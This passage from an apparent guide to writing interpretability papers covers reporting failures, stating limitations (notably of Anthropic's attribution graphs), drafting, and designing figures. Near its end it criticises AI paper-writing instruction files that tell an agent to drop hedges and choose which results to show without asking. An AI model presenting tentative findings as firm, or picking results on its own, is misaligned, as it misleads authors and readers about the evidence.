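A full chronology makes a write-up harder to read. Nanda treats readers' time and attention as scarce, and says that few of them read the appendices. If he had told the Othello story in order in the main post, readers would have had to get through the attention heads and the failed patching ideas before reaching the linear probe, and many would have given up. A long list of failures can even make a write-up less honest in practice, because readers may miss the one that undermines the headline claim if it is the ninth of fifteen.

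Authors can avoid this by deciding whether to include a failure the same way they decide whether to include any other finding. The number of hypotheses tried and the post-hoc labels take only a sentence or two and belong next to the results they qualify. Elhage and colleagues were right to put the hidden features in SoLU models among their key results, because those features directly affected the main claim. A plot that showed nothing or a setting that crashed the training run can go in the log.

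When a paper's main claim is negative, the failed attempts are the evidence, so more of them belong in the main text. The conclusion can still come first. Smith and colleagues, for example, report in a short opening summary that SAEs did worse than linear probes, so readers get the main result even if they stop there.

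## Stating limitations

A correct, honestly reported result may still hold only for one model, or only for what one tool can detect. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) define a limitation as a drawback in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. (They are a different group from the Smith and colleagues who tested SAEs at Google DeepMind.) One researcher they interviewed described a limitation as anything that puts an asterisk on the conclusion. This description is useful because an asterisk marks a particular claim, whereas writing only that "our method has limitations" leaves readers unsure which claim to doubt.

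### Scope, method and interpretation

Limits of scope concern the models and prompts the researchers studied. Researchers found the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small using 15 sentence templates, so the finding does not support claims about larger models or ordinary prose. Authors can usually address these limits by narrowing their claims.

Limits of method concern what the tool can't detect. Narrowing the claim to one model doesn't remove these limits, because the tool will miss the same things in that model too. Authors need to say what sort of mechanism the tool would miss, and preferably show a case where it missed one.

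Limits of interpretation concern the false conclusions readers may draw from a true statement. For example, Joshi and colleagues warn that their figures on wording don't show that the findings themselves are untrustworthy. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests listing common misconceptions, and ways readers might "over-update" on the work, while the paper is still in bullet points. At that stage, an author can still change the claim instead of adding a warning to it.

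### Saying which claim suffers, and by how much

Smith and colleagues based part of their guidance on a four-step procedure from medical research. The author first says where in the study a limitation arises, then explains its possible effects so that readers know what they can still believe. Next, the author describes the alternatives and why the researchers didn't choose them, and finally reports anything they did to reduce the problem.

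The *REAL ML* paper also describes three styles of limitations section. In a confessional, authors beg forgiveness for their flaws. In a dismissal, they mention a flaw only to wave it away, and in a reflection they work out what it does to their conclusions. For the name-copying study, the three might read like this:

- **Confessional:** "Unfortunately, we only had time to study one model."
- **Dismissal:** "We studied one model, but we expect similar circuits elsewhere."
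- **Reflection:** "We studied only GPT-2 small. A first look at GPT-2 medium suggested that it behaves in a more complicated way, so our circuit should not be used to predict what larger models do."

An author can sometimes calculate how much a limitation weakens a claim. Suppose a researcher traces 100 prompts, gets a clear picture for 25 of them, and sees two-step reasoning in 20 of those. The claim that the model sometimes reasons in two steps is unaffected. But the model may have used two-step reasoning on any number of the 75 unclear prompts, so the true share of the 100 prompts is somewhere between 20% and 95%, and the researcher can't conclude that it is 80%. If no calculation is possible, the author can describe a case where the method failed, which at least shows readers what failure looks like.

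### The limits of attribution graphs

Two Anthropic papers from March 2025 do much of this. *Circuit Tracing* introduces attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

Before presenting any results, Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that their examples are successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and present them only as existence proofs. The success rate therefore weakens any claim about how common a mechanism is, but not the claim that it exists. The figure is rough because they don't say there how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying. They then argue that the best way to judge a method is by case studies like these, just as the best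 way to judge a microscope is by the discoveries made with it. This argument is persuasive only because they gave the success rate, since readers who saw only the successes couldn't tell how often the method fails.

Other limits appear next to the finding they affect. In one case study, Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and features for the rhyme "rabbit" become active before it begins the second line. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model "often" plans like this, then add that they found planned words in about half the poems they investigated. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their features don't include every word it plans. If every case they detected was real, the model planned in about half of those poems or more.

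A more serious gap in the method is that it doesn't explain attention. The replacement model substitutes features for the MLP layers, but copies the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each earlier one) from the original model. A graph can therefore show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved. According to *Circuit Tracing*, this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases, two of which it describes. In the first, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". Older methods could explain this, so *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that the new one is in some ways a step backwards. The second is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended.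 The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also say where this gap affects their own results. They asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23423 and suggested an answer. The graph shows the model working backwards from the suggestion, but they say they can't explain why it attends to the suggestion at all.

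A limitation can also go out of date. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) presents a way to identify the signals that make an attention head attend where it does, without using a replacement model. The attention gap is therefore best described as a limit of the 2025 method rather than of circuit tracing in general.

The replacement model also fails to reproduce some of the original model's activity, and error nodes make up the difference. In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. For less extreme cases, they use two scores, one that counts only complete explanations and another that also counts partial ones. One example graph scored 0.61 on the first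 and 0.80 on the second.

The diagrams leave out more than this, because the researchers prune the graphs to make them readable. For one prompt, the partial-credit score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default) and 0.58 with 27. Readers would know how much a diagram leaves out if its caption included this score.

Even if the replacement model reproduced every activation perfectly, it might do so by different steps. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident, so 50% isn't an average for ordinary text. Each graph includes corrections that make its output match the original's exactly on that prompt, so the figure doesn't mean that half the graphs are wrong. But because the corrections guarantee this match,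 it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

To test whether the mechanisms match, the researchers perturbed both models in the same way and compared what changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of roughly 37 degrees). The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Claims based on a graph are therefore better supported for effects a few layers away than for effects many layers away.

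The interventions that support individual findings have limits too. Lindsey and colleagues usually altered several features at once, and they tried the intervention at different layers and used whichever gave the largest effect. Choosing the layer this way tends to exaggerate the effect. The technique also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and intervention, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

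*Circuit Tracing* reports "numerous mistakes" in the feature labels that the researchers had assigned from text examples alone. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They could check the labels for addition because they could record what each feature did on every problem in the range they studied. They expect labels to be less reliable for fuzzier subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal. Other researchers could also estimate a tool's error rate on a task with known answers before using it on one without.

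### What the public summary leaves out

Most people who heard about this work probably didn't read either paper. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), published on the same day, is a much shorter account for general readers. Its one paragraph on limitations comes before the detailed findings and lists three: the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

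These are all limits of method, and the paragraph doesn't connect them to particular findings. The summary never mentions that the method gave satisfying insight for only a quarter of prompts, or that it can't explain attention. It describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This may only mean that each task is an example of a behaviour, but readers could easily take it to mean that the team chose a representative sample, when the paper says the opposite. Some of the qualifications on individual findings have disappeared too:

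| Finding | The paper | The public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming couplets | Planned words turned up in about half the poems | "Claude plans ahead" |
| The capital of the state containing Dallas | Two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" | The model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" |
| The cosine of 23423 | The graph shows no real calculation, but the method could have missed one | The techniques "reveal no evidence at all" of the calculation |

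The last statement in the summary is true, but it means little unless readers also know that the method often misses things. Anthropic could have added the seven words "in about half the poems we examined", even though a summary has to leave out most details and this one refers readers to the papers for them.

### Does candour pay?

For the *REAL ML* study, Smith and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers and surveyed another four. More than half brought up the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers might reject a paper for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and disclosed only some of the known ones to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four, partly for the same reason. A third said that reviewers value general results, so authors want to make their work sound more general than it is.

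Researchers also had trouble stating limitations for reasons other than fear. Junior researchers found limitations hard to recognise, partly because few published papers discuss them. Two participants said their advisers had told them they listed too many. More experienced researchers felt confident, but two of those who reported no difficulty could define limitations only as a lack of generality or robustness. Several researchers also complained about page limits and didn't know which limitations to put first. One participant's collaborators kept asking for a "Richter scale" to rate the severity of limitations.

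In 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to state their work's limitations and to do so in a separate section. A year later, Smith and colleagues wrote that disclosing limitations was still uncommon in the field, and that they knew of no major machine-learning venue that required a limitations section.

Nanda disagrees with researchers who worry about stating limitations. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he says he thinks much better of work that acknowledges its limitations up front, and that the competent researchers whose opinions matter most can see through hype. But he isn't sure whether candour makes a paper easier or harder to publish.

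Nanda and the worried researchers could both be right, since they are talking about different readers. An experienced colleague may admire a frank limitations section that an overworked reviewer uses as a list of reasons to reject the paper. Neither side has measured how reviewers respond to these sections. Smith and colleagues recorded what researchers believe about reviewers, and they recruited mostly through social media, so they may have attracted people with an unusual interest in limitations. Nanda is established enough that a few rejections would do him little harm, as he more or less admits. The attribution-graph papers don't settle the question either, because they appeared on a site the researchers control, where no reviewer could reject them.

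A limitation probably does less harm with reviewers if the authors have already tested how much it matters. Nanda starts out doubting any bold paper, but he can find one very exciting if the authors have anticipated the flaw he suspects and can show that it isn't one. When space is short, authors can rank their limitations by assuming the worst about each one and checking whether the headline claim would still hold. Any that would overturn the claim belong in the abstract or introduction, and some biomedical journals already require limitations in the abstract. Those that would only change a detail can go next to that detail, as the note about the poems does.

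## Writing the text and drawing static figures

Once an author has settled the claims, evidence and limitations in a page of notes, *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* recommends expanding the notes in stages and rereading the result after each one, because rushing a stage tends to waste time later.

### From bullet points to prose

Nanda's stages are:

1. Check that the bullet points give the claims, the reasons they matter and the key experiments.
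2. Outline the introduction, still in bullet points, and add citations and the few concepts a reader needs.
3. Outline the whole paper. For each item, ask what would go wrong without it, and cut it if there is no good answer.
4. Collect the key results and draft the figures.
5. Write the prose, with full technical detail.
6. Edit repeatedly, and polish the figures.

The figures come before the prose because a draft figure may show that the results don't support the story, and an outline is easier to change than eight finished pages. Nanda admits that the results aren't always ready in time, and suggests switching from research to writing a month before a conference deadline.

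He also wants feedback at every stage, and finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on dense prose. Authors without a supervisor can swap drafts with another author. Farquhar's *How to Write ML Papers* recommends a similar process, in which the team reviews an outline of the sections, then of the paragraphs, then of the ideas in each paragraph. But a colleague who has commented on three outlines knows too much to notice what the prose leaves out, so it makes sense to save at least one reader for the full draft.

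Readers often can't explain why they misunderstood something, and may not realise they did. Farquhar therefore expects the author to work out which passage caused a misreading. He cuts words first, but later removes whole sentences and subsections, because overly compressed text is painful to read. Carlini has software read his drafts aloud, and says it reveals problems he would never have caught himself.

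### Equal time for unequal parts

Nanda advises authors to divide their writing time about equally between the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. He reasons that each of the four gets about the same total attention if you multiply the number of readers by the time each one spends. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

| Part | Readers | Minutes each | Total minutes |
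|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Introduction | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Figures | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |

Under the rule, an abstract would take five days of a month with 20 working days. Nanda says he is only half joking. Bau Lab says an abstract should be 150–250 words. Carlini often rewrites his four or five times, and even more often ends up without a version he likes.

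The calculation gives every minute of reading equal weight, but some minutes probably matter more than others. The 25 people who read everything include those who will try to replicate the finding, and a missing detail in the methods may stop them. The rule is more useful as a warning against leaving the abstract to the last hour than as a timetable.

By the same logic, the title deserves a fifth of the time, though Nanda admits he hasn't figured out how to spend that much time on one. Carlini estimates that only one in a hundred people who read a title go on to read the paper, but he thinks any accurate title will do. Bau Lab cares more about titles, and thinks a paper called "Shiftable Multiscale Transforms" should have been called "What's Wrong with Wavelets?"

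### The abstract, sentence by sentence

Nanda's annotated example is the abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), one of his own papers. Its first five sentences do the following jobs:

1. The first gives background that nobody would dispute, which is that developers train chat models to obey harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. This tells readers what part of machine learning the paper is about.
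2. The second identifies a gap. Refusal is widespread in chat models, but researchers don't understand the mechanism well.
3. The third states the main claim and its scope, which is 13 open-source chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.
4. The fourth explains what the claim means and makes clear that the evidence is causal.
5. The fifth introduces a second contribution that builds on the first.

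Nanda's general template gives each further result or claim its own sentence. The last one or two sentences cover why the work matters and how strong the evidence is, for instance whether the paper is a preliminary step or a recommendation for practice.

The third and fourth sentences also correct two impressions the title could give. The third says how many models the researchers tested, whereas the title refers to language models in general. The fourth says that they found a separate direction for each model, since "a single direction" could also mean one that all models share.

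Carlini's abstracts usually give the topic, the problem, the results and methods in either order, and the reason the work matters. Farquhar puts the achievement first and then explains why it is hard and important. Carlini sometimes does the same when the topic is very broad or the paper is for specialists. An interpretability researcher may not need to be told that a mechanism is unknown, but a reviewer from another field probably does.

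All three advisers want the abstract to include a specific number, and Farquhar asks for the "most remarkable" one. Choosing that one is risky in interpretability, because the same circuit can score very differently under different procedures and the most remarkable number may be the least representative. The number that bears most directly on the headline claim is a safer choice. The numbers in the refusal paper's third sentence aren't scores, but they show how widely the researchers tested the claim.

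### Introduction, body and appendices

Nanda recommends an introduction that makes the same points as the abstract but adds definitions and citations. It starts with the topic and the question, then explains what researchers already know and which techniques the paper relies on. It then states the main claim precisely, gives the best evidence for it, explains the implications and ends with a bulleted list of contributions. He isn't worried about repetition, because readers need to see a complicated idea several times in different words.

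Farquhar recommends an introduction of about one page, without an opening paragraph about how important language models are. Carlini normally allows up to two pages, but once spent three persuading theoretical cryptographers that stealing a neural network's weights was a problem in their own field. Nanda's grokking paper had a similar difficulty, since many readers had never encountered the idea of reverse engineering a network from its weights. But NeurIPS (2026) allows only nine pages for the main text, including figures, so a three-page introduction would take a third of the space.

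Nanda would define a sparse autoencoder but not a transformer. He puts terms that are new to the paper in a separate section from the background, so that readers can tell what the authors invented. Bau Lab suggests showing the technique early on a toy example, such as one neuron or one prompt. In a paper on the name-copying circuit, the sentence about Mary and John could be that example.

The main text usually describes all the methods and then all the results. This order works well when the experiments use similar methods. A study that compares probes on 113 datasets can describe the probes once and give each experiment a subsection in the results. The order works badly when the evidence is more varied. The case for curve detectors, for example, rested on seven kinds of evidence. If a paper described all seven methods first, readers would have forgotten the first one by the time they reached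 its result. Nanda instead gives each kind of evidence its own section, covering the method, the result and how they relate to the overall theme. Many papers about mechanisms need this structure because they combine readings of the weights, interventions and examples.

For each experiment, Farquhar wants authors to name the claim it supports, describe the setting and tell readers which line or point in the figure to look at. Writing this also forces authors to look at the figure again. He says he very often reviews papers that describe their own graphs incorrectly.

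Bau Lab passes on two tips about equations. The computer scientist Donald Knuth recommends writing sentences that still flow if the reader replaces most of the formulas with "blah". The physicist David Mermin recommends identifying an equation by a phrase as well as a number, such as "the faithfulness ratio (2)" instead of "(2)".

Everything else goes in the appendices. Nanda suggests treating the main text as the highlights of a much longer document. He doesn't think authors need to polish the appendices, since hardly anyone reads them. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that they don't have to read supplementary material. A full list of prompts can therefore go in an appendix, but any detail that could change the headline claim belongs in the main text. For example, authors should report there if a circuit's score depends on which sentences were used to compute the averages for an ablation.

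Nanda thinks conclusion sections are often useless and that authors can skip them, while Carlini wants a conclusion that tells readers what to take away after they have spent an hour on the technical details. Bau Lab warns against ending with a list of future work, because authors get no credit for things they haven't done.

### Writing for people who skim

Bau Lab and Carlini both expect most readers to skim, and want the main story to be clear from the figures and captions alone. Bau Lab describes readers as a pyramid in which many people glance at the title, fewer read the abstract or look at the figures, and very few read every word. It considers those last readers the most important because they include the reviewers.

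Carlini is more concerned with people deciding whether to read the paper. He reads most papers to find the one sentence that states what is new and useful, and reads only a few each month in full. He suggests that the first figure might explain the problem, the second the algorithm, and later ones the details and results. Each caption should include a one-sentence takeaway. If the author can't write that sentence, or can't explain the figure in a caption, the figure is too complicated.

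Bau Lab's assumption about reviewers may be too hopeful. Bau Lab describes them as busy on the same page, and Farquhar expects them to rush, so they may rely on the captions too. Carlini's rule is therefore useful even for a paper that only reviewers will read closely, but it should be extended for interpretability. A reader who sees only "Head 9 copies the name" will miss any qualification in the text, so the caption should also include the prompts for which this holds and how the researchers found out.

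Nanda would like readers to understand everything from a figure and its caption, though he calls this ambitious. He recommends deciding what readers should learn from a figure before choosing the type of plot, and making the most important line dark and the others pale. He also advises against using red and green to convey key information, since about 4% of people are red-green colourblind.

### The first-page diagram

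Many readers skip the text and go straight to the first figure. Farquhar puts it at the top right of the first page, opposite the abstract, in a two-column paper, and at the top of the second page in a one-column paper. The figure can combine several key graphs or be an explanatory diagram. Nanda judges a diagram by whether it would catch people's attention as the first image in a social media thread about the paper.

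The figure should show the paper's headline claim. In the modular addition paper, it shows how a network can add numbers by combining rotations. The caption should name the model and the task, and distinguish what the researchers measured from what they drew to explain it. It might read: "The algorithm we propose for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Five waves of this form explain 95% of the variance in its output scores."

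A diagram like this can mislead because it shows the explanation instead of the data. Three boxes joined by arrows look the same whether the algorithm accounts for 95% of the variance or 40%, and they leave out any neurons that nobody could explain. If the diagram shows an example prompt, the caption should say whether the output is real and how the authors chose the example.

### The patching heatmap

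A patching heatmap is a grid in which each cell's colour shows the effect of patching one part of the network, such as one layer at one word in the prompt. Readers should come away knowing where patching changes the answer. For example, strong effects might appear at the repeated name in early layers and at the last word in later layers, which would suggest that information moves from the name to the last word.

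Researchers have to state in the caption what they patched, in which direction, on how many prompts and with which metric. A caption for an imaginary heatmap could read: "Patching from clean to corrupted prompts restores the right name mainly at the last word, after layer 8. Colour shows the share of the logit-difference gap restored (0 = corrupted run, 1 = clean run), averaged over 500 prompts. White is zero."

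The last sentence is important because a badly chosen colour scale can change the apparent result. Nanda recommends a scale that runs from white at zero to dark at the maximum for data that is never negative. For data with both signs, he recommends a red-to-blue scale with white at zero. But selecting a red-to-blue scale isn't enough, because plotting software often stretches it to fit the data. Suppose the effects range from −0.2 to 1.0. The midpoint of that range is:

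(−0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.4

If a diverging colour scale runs from −0.2 to 1.0, its white midpoint is at 0.4, so a component that restores 40% of the gap looks as if patching it did nothing. A component with no effect gets two-thirds of the full negative colour, because it is 0.4 below the midpoint and the scale extends only 0.6 in that direction. Most components in a typical heatmap have almost no effect, so most of the grid will look as if it works against the right answer. A scale from −1.0 to 1.0 fixes this by putting white at zero.

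Two heatmaps with separate scales can also mislead, because an effect of 0.05 in one may look as strong as an effect of 0.9 in the other. Even on a correct scale, a white cell doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. Patching it may help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half, or the component may matter only in combination with others.

Farquhar would ideally like figures to work in black and white too. That is difficult with this kind of scale because dark red and dark blue both turn into dark grey. Printing signed numbers in the most important cells solves the problem.

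### The circuit diagram

A circuit diagram shows components as boxes or dots and the connections between them as arrows. It should make clear what each group of components does and how information passes from one group to the next. For the name-copying circuit, it should show the path from the heads that detect the repeated name to the Name Mover Heads.

Readers will assume that every arrow in a circuit diagram is an experimental result, so the caption should explain what an arrow means and whether the researchers tested each connection or inferred it. The caption should also give the circuit's faithfulness score, with the metric and the type of ablation, and list what the diagram leaves out, such as the MLPs in the name-copying circuit.

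When a circuit diagram misleads, it is usually because omitted parts look absent from the model. After authors prune the weak connections, readers can't tell a removed connection from one that never existed. Drawing every arrow the same way also makes a weak or unstable connection look like a strong one. Authors can vary arrow thickness with effect size, use dashed lines for connections they didn't test, and put the unpruned diagram in an appendix.

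### Drafting with language models

For writer's block, Nanda suggests giving a language model the outline and some relevant papers and asking for a first draft. He tells authors not to copy the draft into the paper, but says it sometimes contains good ideas, and that annoyance at a bad draft can get them writing. Farquhar thinks almost nobody should use language models for drafting. He prefers asking a model to paraphrase the text, because an incorrect paraphrase often means the author could explain that passage better. Some of his objections concern how badly models wrote in 2024 and may be out of date, but he also argues that authors learn about their work by writing it up, an objection that doesn't depend on how good the models are.

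Since then, people have turned this kind of advice into instructions for AI systems. max-andr's *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (2026) is a file for Anthropic's Claude that combines advice from Nanda and three other researchers. Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing* is a similar set of instructions that comes installed by default with an agent from Nous Research.

Some of the advice changed as it was adapted. The file from max-andr calls results "obtained before formulating your claim" more impressive, which is backwards, because those are the post-hoc ones. It also tells the model to match its confidence to the evidence but to drop hedge words almost always, and the second instruction could easily lead it to present a tentative finding as firm. skills.sh's *ml paper writing*, which is also based on Nanda's idea of a narrative, tells an agent to "make a choice, flag it" rather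 than stop and ask which results to show. An author who accepts that choice without looking at the other results can't know whether the paper is cherry-picked.

Conferences differ on what use of language models authors must disclose. NeurIPS doesn't require authors to document help with grammar and editing, but holds them responsible for all the text, figures and references, and doesn't accept a language model as an author. ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model for its 2026 conference. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires a disclosure section and disclosure of help with interpreting results or proposing hypotheses, but only recommends disclosing help with drafting text or making figures. An agent that decides which results support a claim is arguably interpreting them, so authors who use one this way should disclose it even if they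 rewrote every sentence themselves.

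## Interactive figures and articles

Unlike a static figure, an interactive one lets readers look beyond the cases its author selected. They can open a feature the text doesn't mention, change a setting and see what happens, or click on a component to find out what influences it. This is especially useful in interpretability, where much of the evidence consists of examples and readers have good reason to worry about cherry-picking. But the author still decides what appears when the page loads, and the figure usually simplifies the underlying data in ways readers can't see.

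### A map of an image classifier

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives readers a map of what one layer of a network responds to. The network is InceptionV1, the image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and cars. The researchers made each map as follows:

1. They ran a million images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each image. This gave them a million lists of numbers, with perhaps 512 numbers in each.
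2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar lists near each other on a flat surface.
3. They drew a grid over the surface and averaged the activations in each cell.
4. For each average, they generated a picture that would produce similar activations, and labelled it with the class it most supports.

In a middle layer, animal heads appear at the top left, with fur, legs, sandy ground and water below them. Readers can switch between layers, or pick a class and fade out everything that doesn't contribute to it. For "fireboat", the next layer shows clusters of windows, cranes and water.

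The researchers also used the maps to predict mistakes the network would make. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network called it a great white shark. They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, with a patch of random noise as a control. The patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. These tests are better evidence for the maps than their striking appearance, because the predictions could have failed.

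A reader can't tell from the map what the averaging has removed. If a cell contains dog ears and cat ears, its picture may match neither, and Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong grid size can hide important features. The map also shows only activations that the sampled images produced. Distances on the map are unreliable too. A path from beach to cliff that looks smooth on the map may not be smooth in the original 512 dimensions, and different UMAP settings can produce a different layout. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, so readers learn little from comparing the maps side by side.

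The researchers explain this near the end of the article. A sentence under the map, such as "each picture is an average, and its position depends on the layout algorithm", would reach more of the readers who need it.

### A browser for thousands of features

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. They built a searchable browser with a page for every feature. Each page shows texts that activate the feature, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how ablating it changes the model's predictions on real text. A second view lists all the features active on each token of a given text.

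Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the features in their detailed case studies because these were easier to analyze. Readers can check this selection by looking at other features in the browser.

One of the case studies shows why the second view is necessary. It examines a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% when the feature is strongly active and 25% when it is barely active, so a page with only the strongest examples would make the feature look more specific than it is. The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random sample, it was inactive on the prefix "al-" five times, and another feature was active in exactly those places. A page listing the texts that activate a feature leaves out these misses, but readers can find them by starting from an Arabic text and seeing which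 features are active on each token.

Neither view includes the part of the model's activity that the SAE does not capture. There are also too many features to look through. At one minute each, viewing 4,096 features would take 68 hours, and viewing the 131,072 features of the largest SAE in the study would take 2,185 hours, or about a working year. In practice, readers see only the features they search for or the article links to, unless the author adds a button that opens a feature at random.

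Browsing can also persuade readers for the wrong reasons. Even random directions in BERT usually had top sentences that seemed to share a pattern, so a browser full of random directions might look meaningful. An author could offer the same browser for a randomised model as a null control, so that readers can compare the two.

### A graph with connections to follow

Attribution graphs are hard to print because a single prompt can involve hundreds of features. In the interface built for the 2025 papers, the reader clicks on a node to see which nodes influence it, which nodes it influences, and texts that activate the feature. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a reader can start at the answer "Austin" and work backwards to see whether "Dallas" influences it directly or through features for Texas.

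According to its documentation, the open-source *circuit-tracer* uses the same interface and lets researchers annotate the graph. They can also test a connection by setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing how the output changes. When Anthropic announced the software in May 2025, it pointed readers to a hosted version where they could trace their own prompts. This works for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A reader who doubts a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku can explore the graphs Anthropic published but can't run a new prompt through Haiku's replacement model.

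The diagrams in an article are simpler than the full graphs because the software first prunes weak nodes and a person then groups related features under a label. Pruning many minor nodes can remove much of the influence on an answer. For example, pruning 100 nodes that each carry 0.3% of the influence removes 30% in total.

Grouping features depends more on judgement. For a prompt beginning "The keys on the cabinet", a researcher might put several features into a group called "plural subject". One might respond to any plural noun and another only to the last word of a plural subject. The label then suggests that the model has identified the grammatical subject, when some of the features may be doing something simpler. If the features in a group push the output in opposite directions and the diagram shows only their total, strong opposing effects can also look like one weak effect.

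Authors can limit the damage by letting readers open each group and see its members, and by saying who grouped the features and whether a second person would have grouped them the same way. The error nodes should be visible from the start, because readers who don't know that part of the graph is unexplained have no reason to look for them. Even with everything displayed, readers can't see why attention moved information from one word to another.

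### Explanations as interfaces

The design ideas behind these figures come largely from the web journal Distill, which Olah and Carter founded. In an update on the journal's first year, its editors described the best explanations as "interfaces to ideas", which give the reader ways to think about a concept and manipulate it (Distill, 2018). They rejected the view that explanation is polish added to a finished idea.

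The editors' example is *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article by Gabriel Goh about a technique that speeds up training by carrying over part of each step into the next. Specialists picture training as a set of components that improve at different speeds. Goh turned this picture into a diagram that readers can adjust. While building it, he discovered that his picture was incomplete, because momentum evens out the components in ways he hadn't expected.

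Making an interactive figure helps authors check an idea even if no reader uses the figure. They have to compute every case a reader could reach, not just the ones a static figure would show, and that includes cases that don't fit their explanation. This takes a lot of work, though, and authors can get much of the benefit from a rough, unpublished version in a notebook.

Distill's editors also wanted to make it easier to go from reading about a result to building on it. Normally a reader has to install software, find the data and work out the code before trying anything. They described a spectrum with smaller steps, from reading to using interactive diagrams, then running notebooks in the browser, then doing new experiments.

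An article on the name-copying circuit could state that certain heads copy the name, then let readers change the names in a diagram and watch where those heads attend. A notebook that reproduces the diagram could then let them run a small experiment, ablating a different head by editing one line. The editors called this "active reproducibility", because the author makes repeating the work convenient as well as technically possible.

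The physicist Michael Nielsen, who was on the journal's steering committee, had higher hopes. In a launch announcement on Y Combinator's website, Nielsen (2017) wrote that "readers" was no longer a sufficient word for people who could change a model and test hypotheses inside an article. He thought researchers might one day do exploratory work there. Tools that trace a reader's own prompts come fairly close to this, although they are hosted on separate sites rather than in the articles.

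Treating an explanation as an interface carries the risk, which the editors' account doesn't mention, that the controls determine which questions a reader can ask. Suppose a figure about modular addition lets readers turn dials to rotate numbers around a circle. It would teach them the Clock algorithm very well, but no dial setting would reveal the Pizza algorithm, a different procedure that some networks learn. A reader who has tried every setting may feel that they have tested the explanation, even though every setting assumes it is correct.

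### Building an interactive figure

Suppose an author wants readers to see how every attention head in GPT-2 small behaves on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The work has four stages:

1. **Compute the activations.** The author runs the prompts and saves the attention patterns. For a 20-token prompt, each of the 144 heads has a 20 × 20 grid, so there are 57,600 numbers.
2. **Export the data.** The author rounds the numbers and saves them in a format that a browser can read, such as JSON. At about six characters per number, one prompt takes roughly 0.35 megabytes and 100 prompts take 35. That is too much to send to a phone at once, so the page should load each prompt when the reader selects it.
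3. **Write the components.** A component is a reusable part of a page, such as a heatmap that redraws itself when the reader picks another head.
4. **Host the page.** If the author has computed everything in advance, the page is just a set of files and almost any web host will do. If readers can type their own prompts, a server has to run the model, and someone has to keep paying for it.

A few values on the finished page are worth comparing with those in the original notebook, because a mistake in the export or the colour scale will affect every view.

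Computing every result in advance can take a long time when readers can change several settings. Conlen (2021), in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, describes an article about a climate model that couldn't run in the browser. His software found every combination of settings a reader could reach and ran the model for each. There were only 22, and they took just under an hour on a laptop. Three sliders with ten positions each allow 1,000 combinations, which would take about 45 hours at the same speed. Authors can reduce this time by offering a few informative settings instead of a continuous slider.

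Several tools save some of this work. The Distill template provides an article's layout, including footnotes, citations and equations, but authors still have to make their own diagrams. PySvelte connects Python, which most interpretability researchers use for experiments, with components written for the web. Anthropic's team released it in December 2021 alongside the first articles in the Transformer Circuits Thread. CircuitsVis is similar and has ready-made components for things like attention patterns that work in notebooks and on web pages. Small research libraries often stop receiving updates when their authors move on, so it makes sense to check the date of the latest release before building a figure on one.

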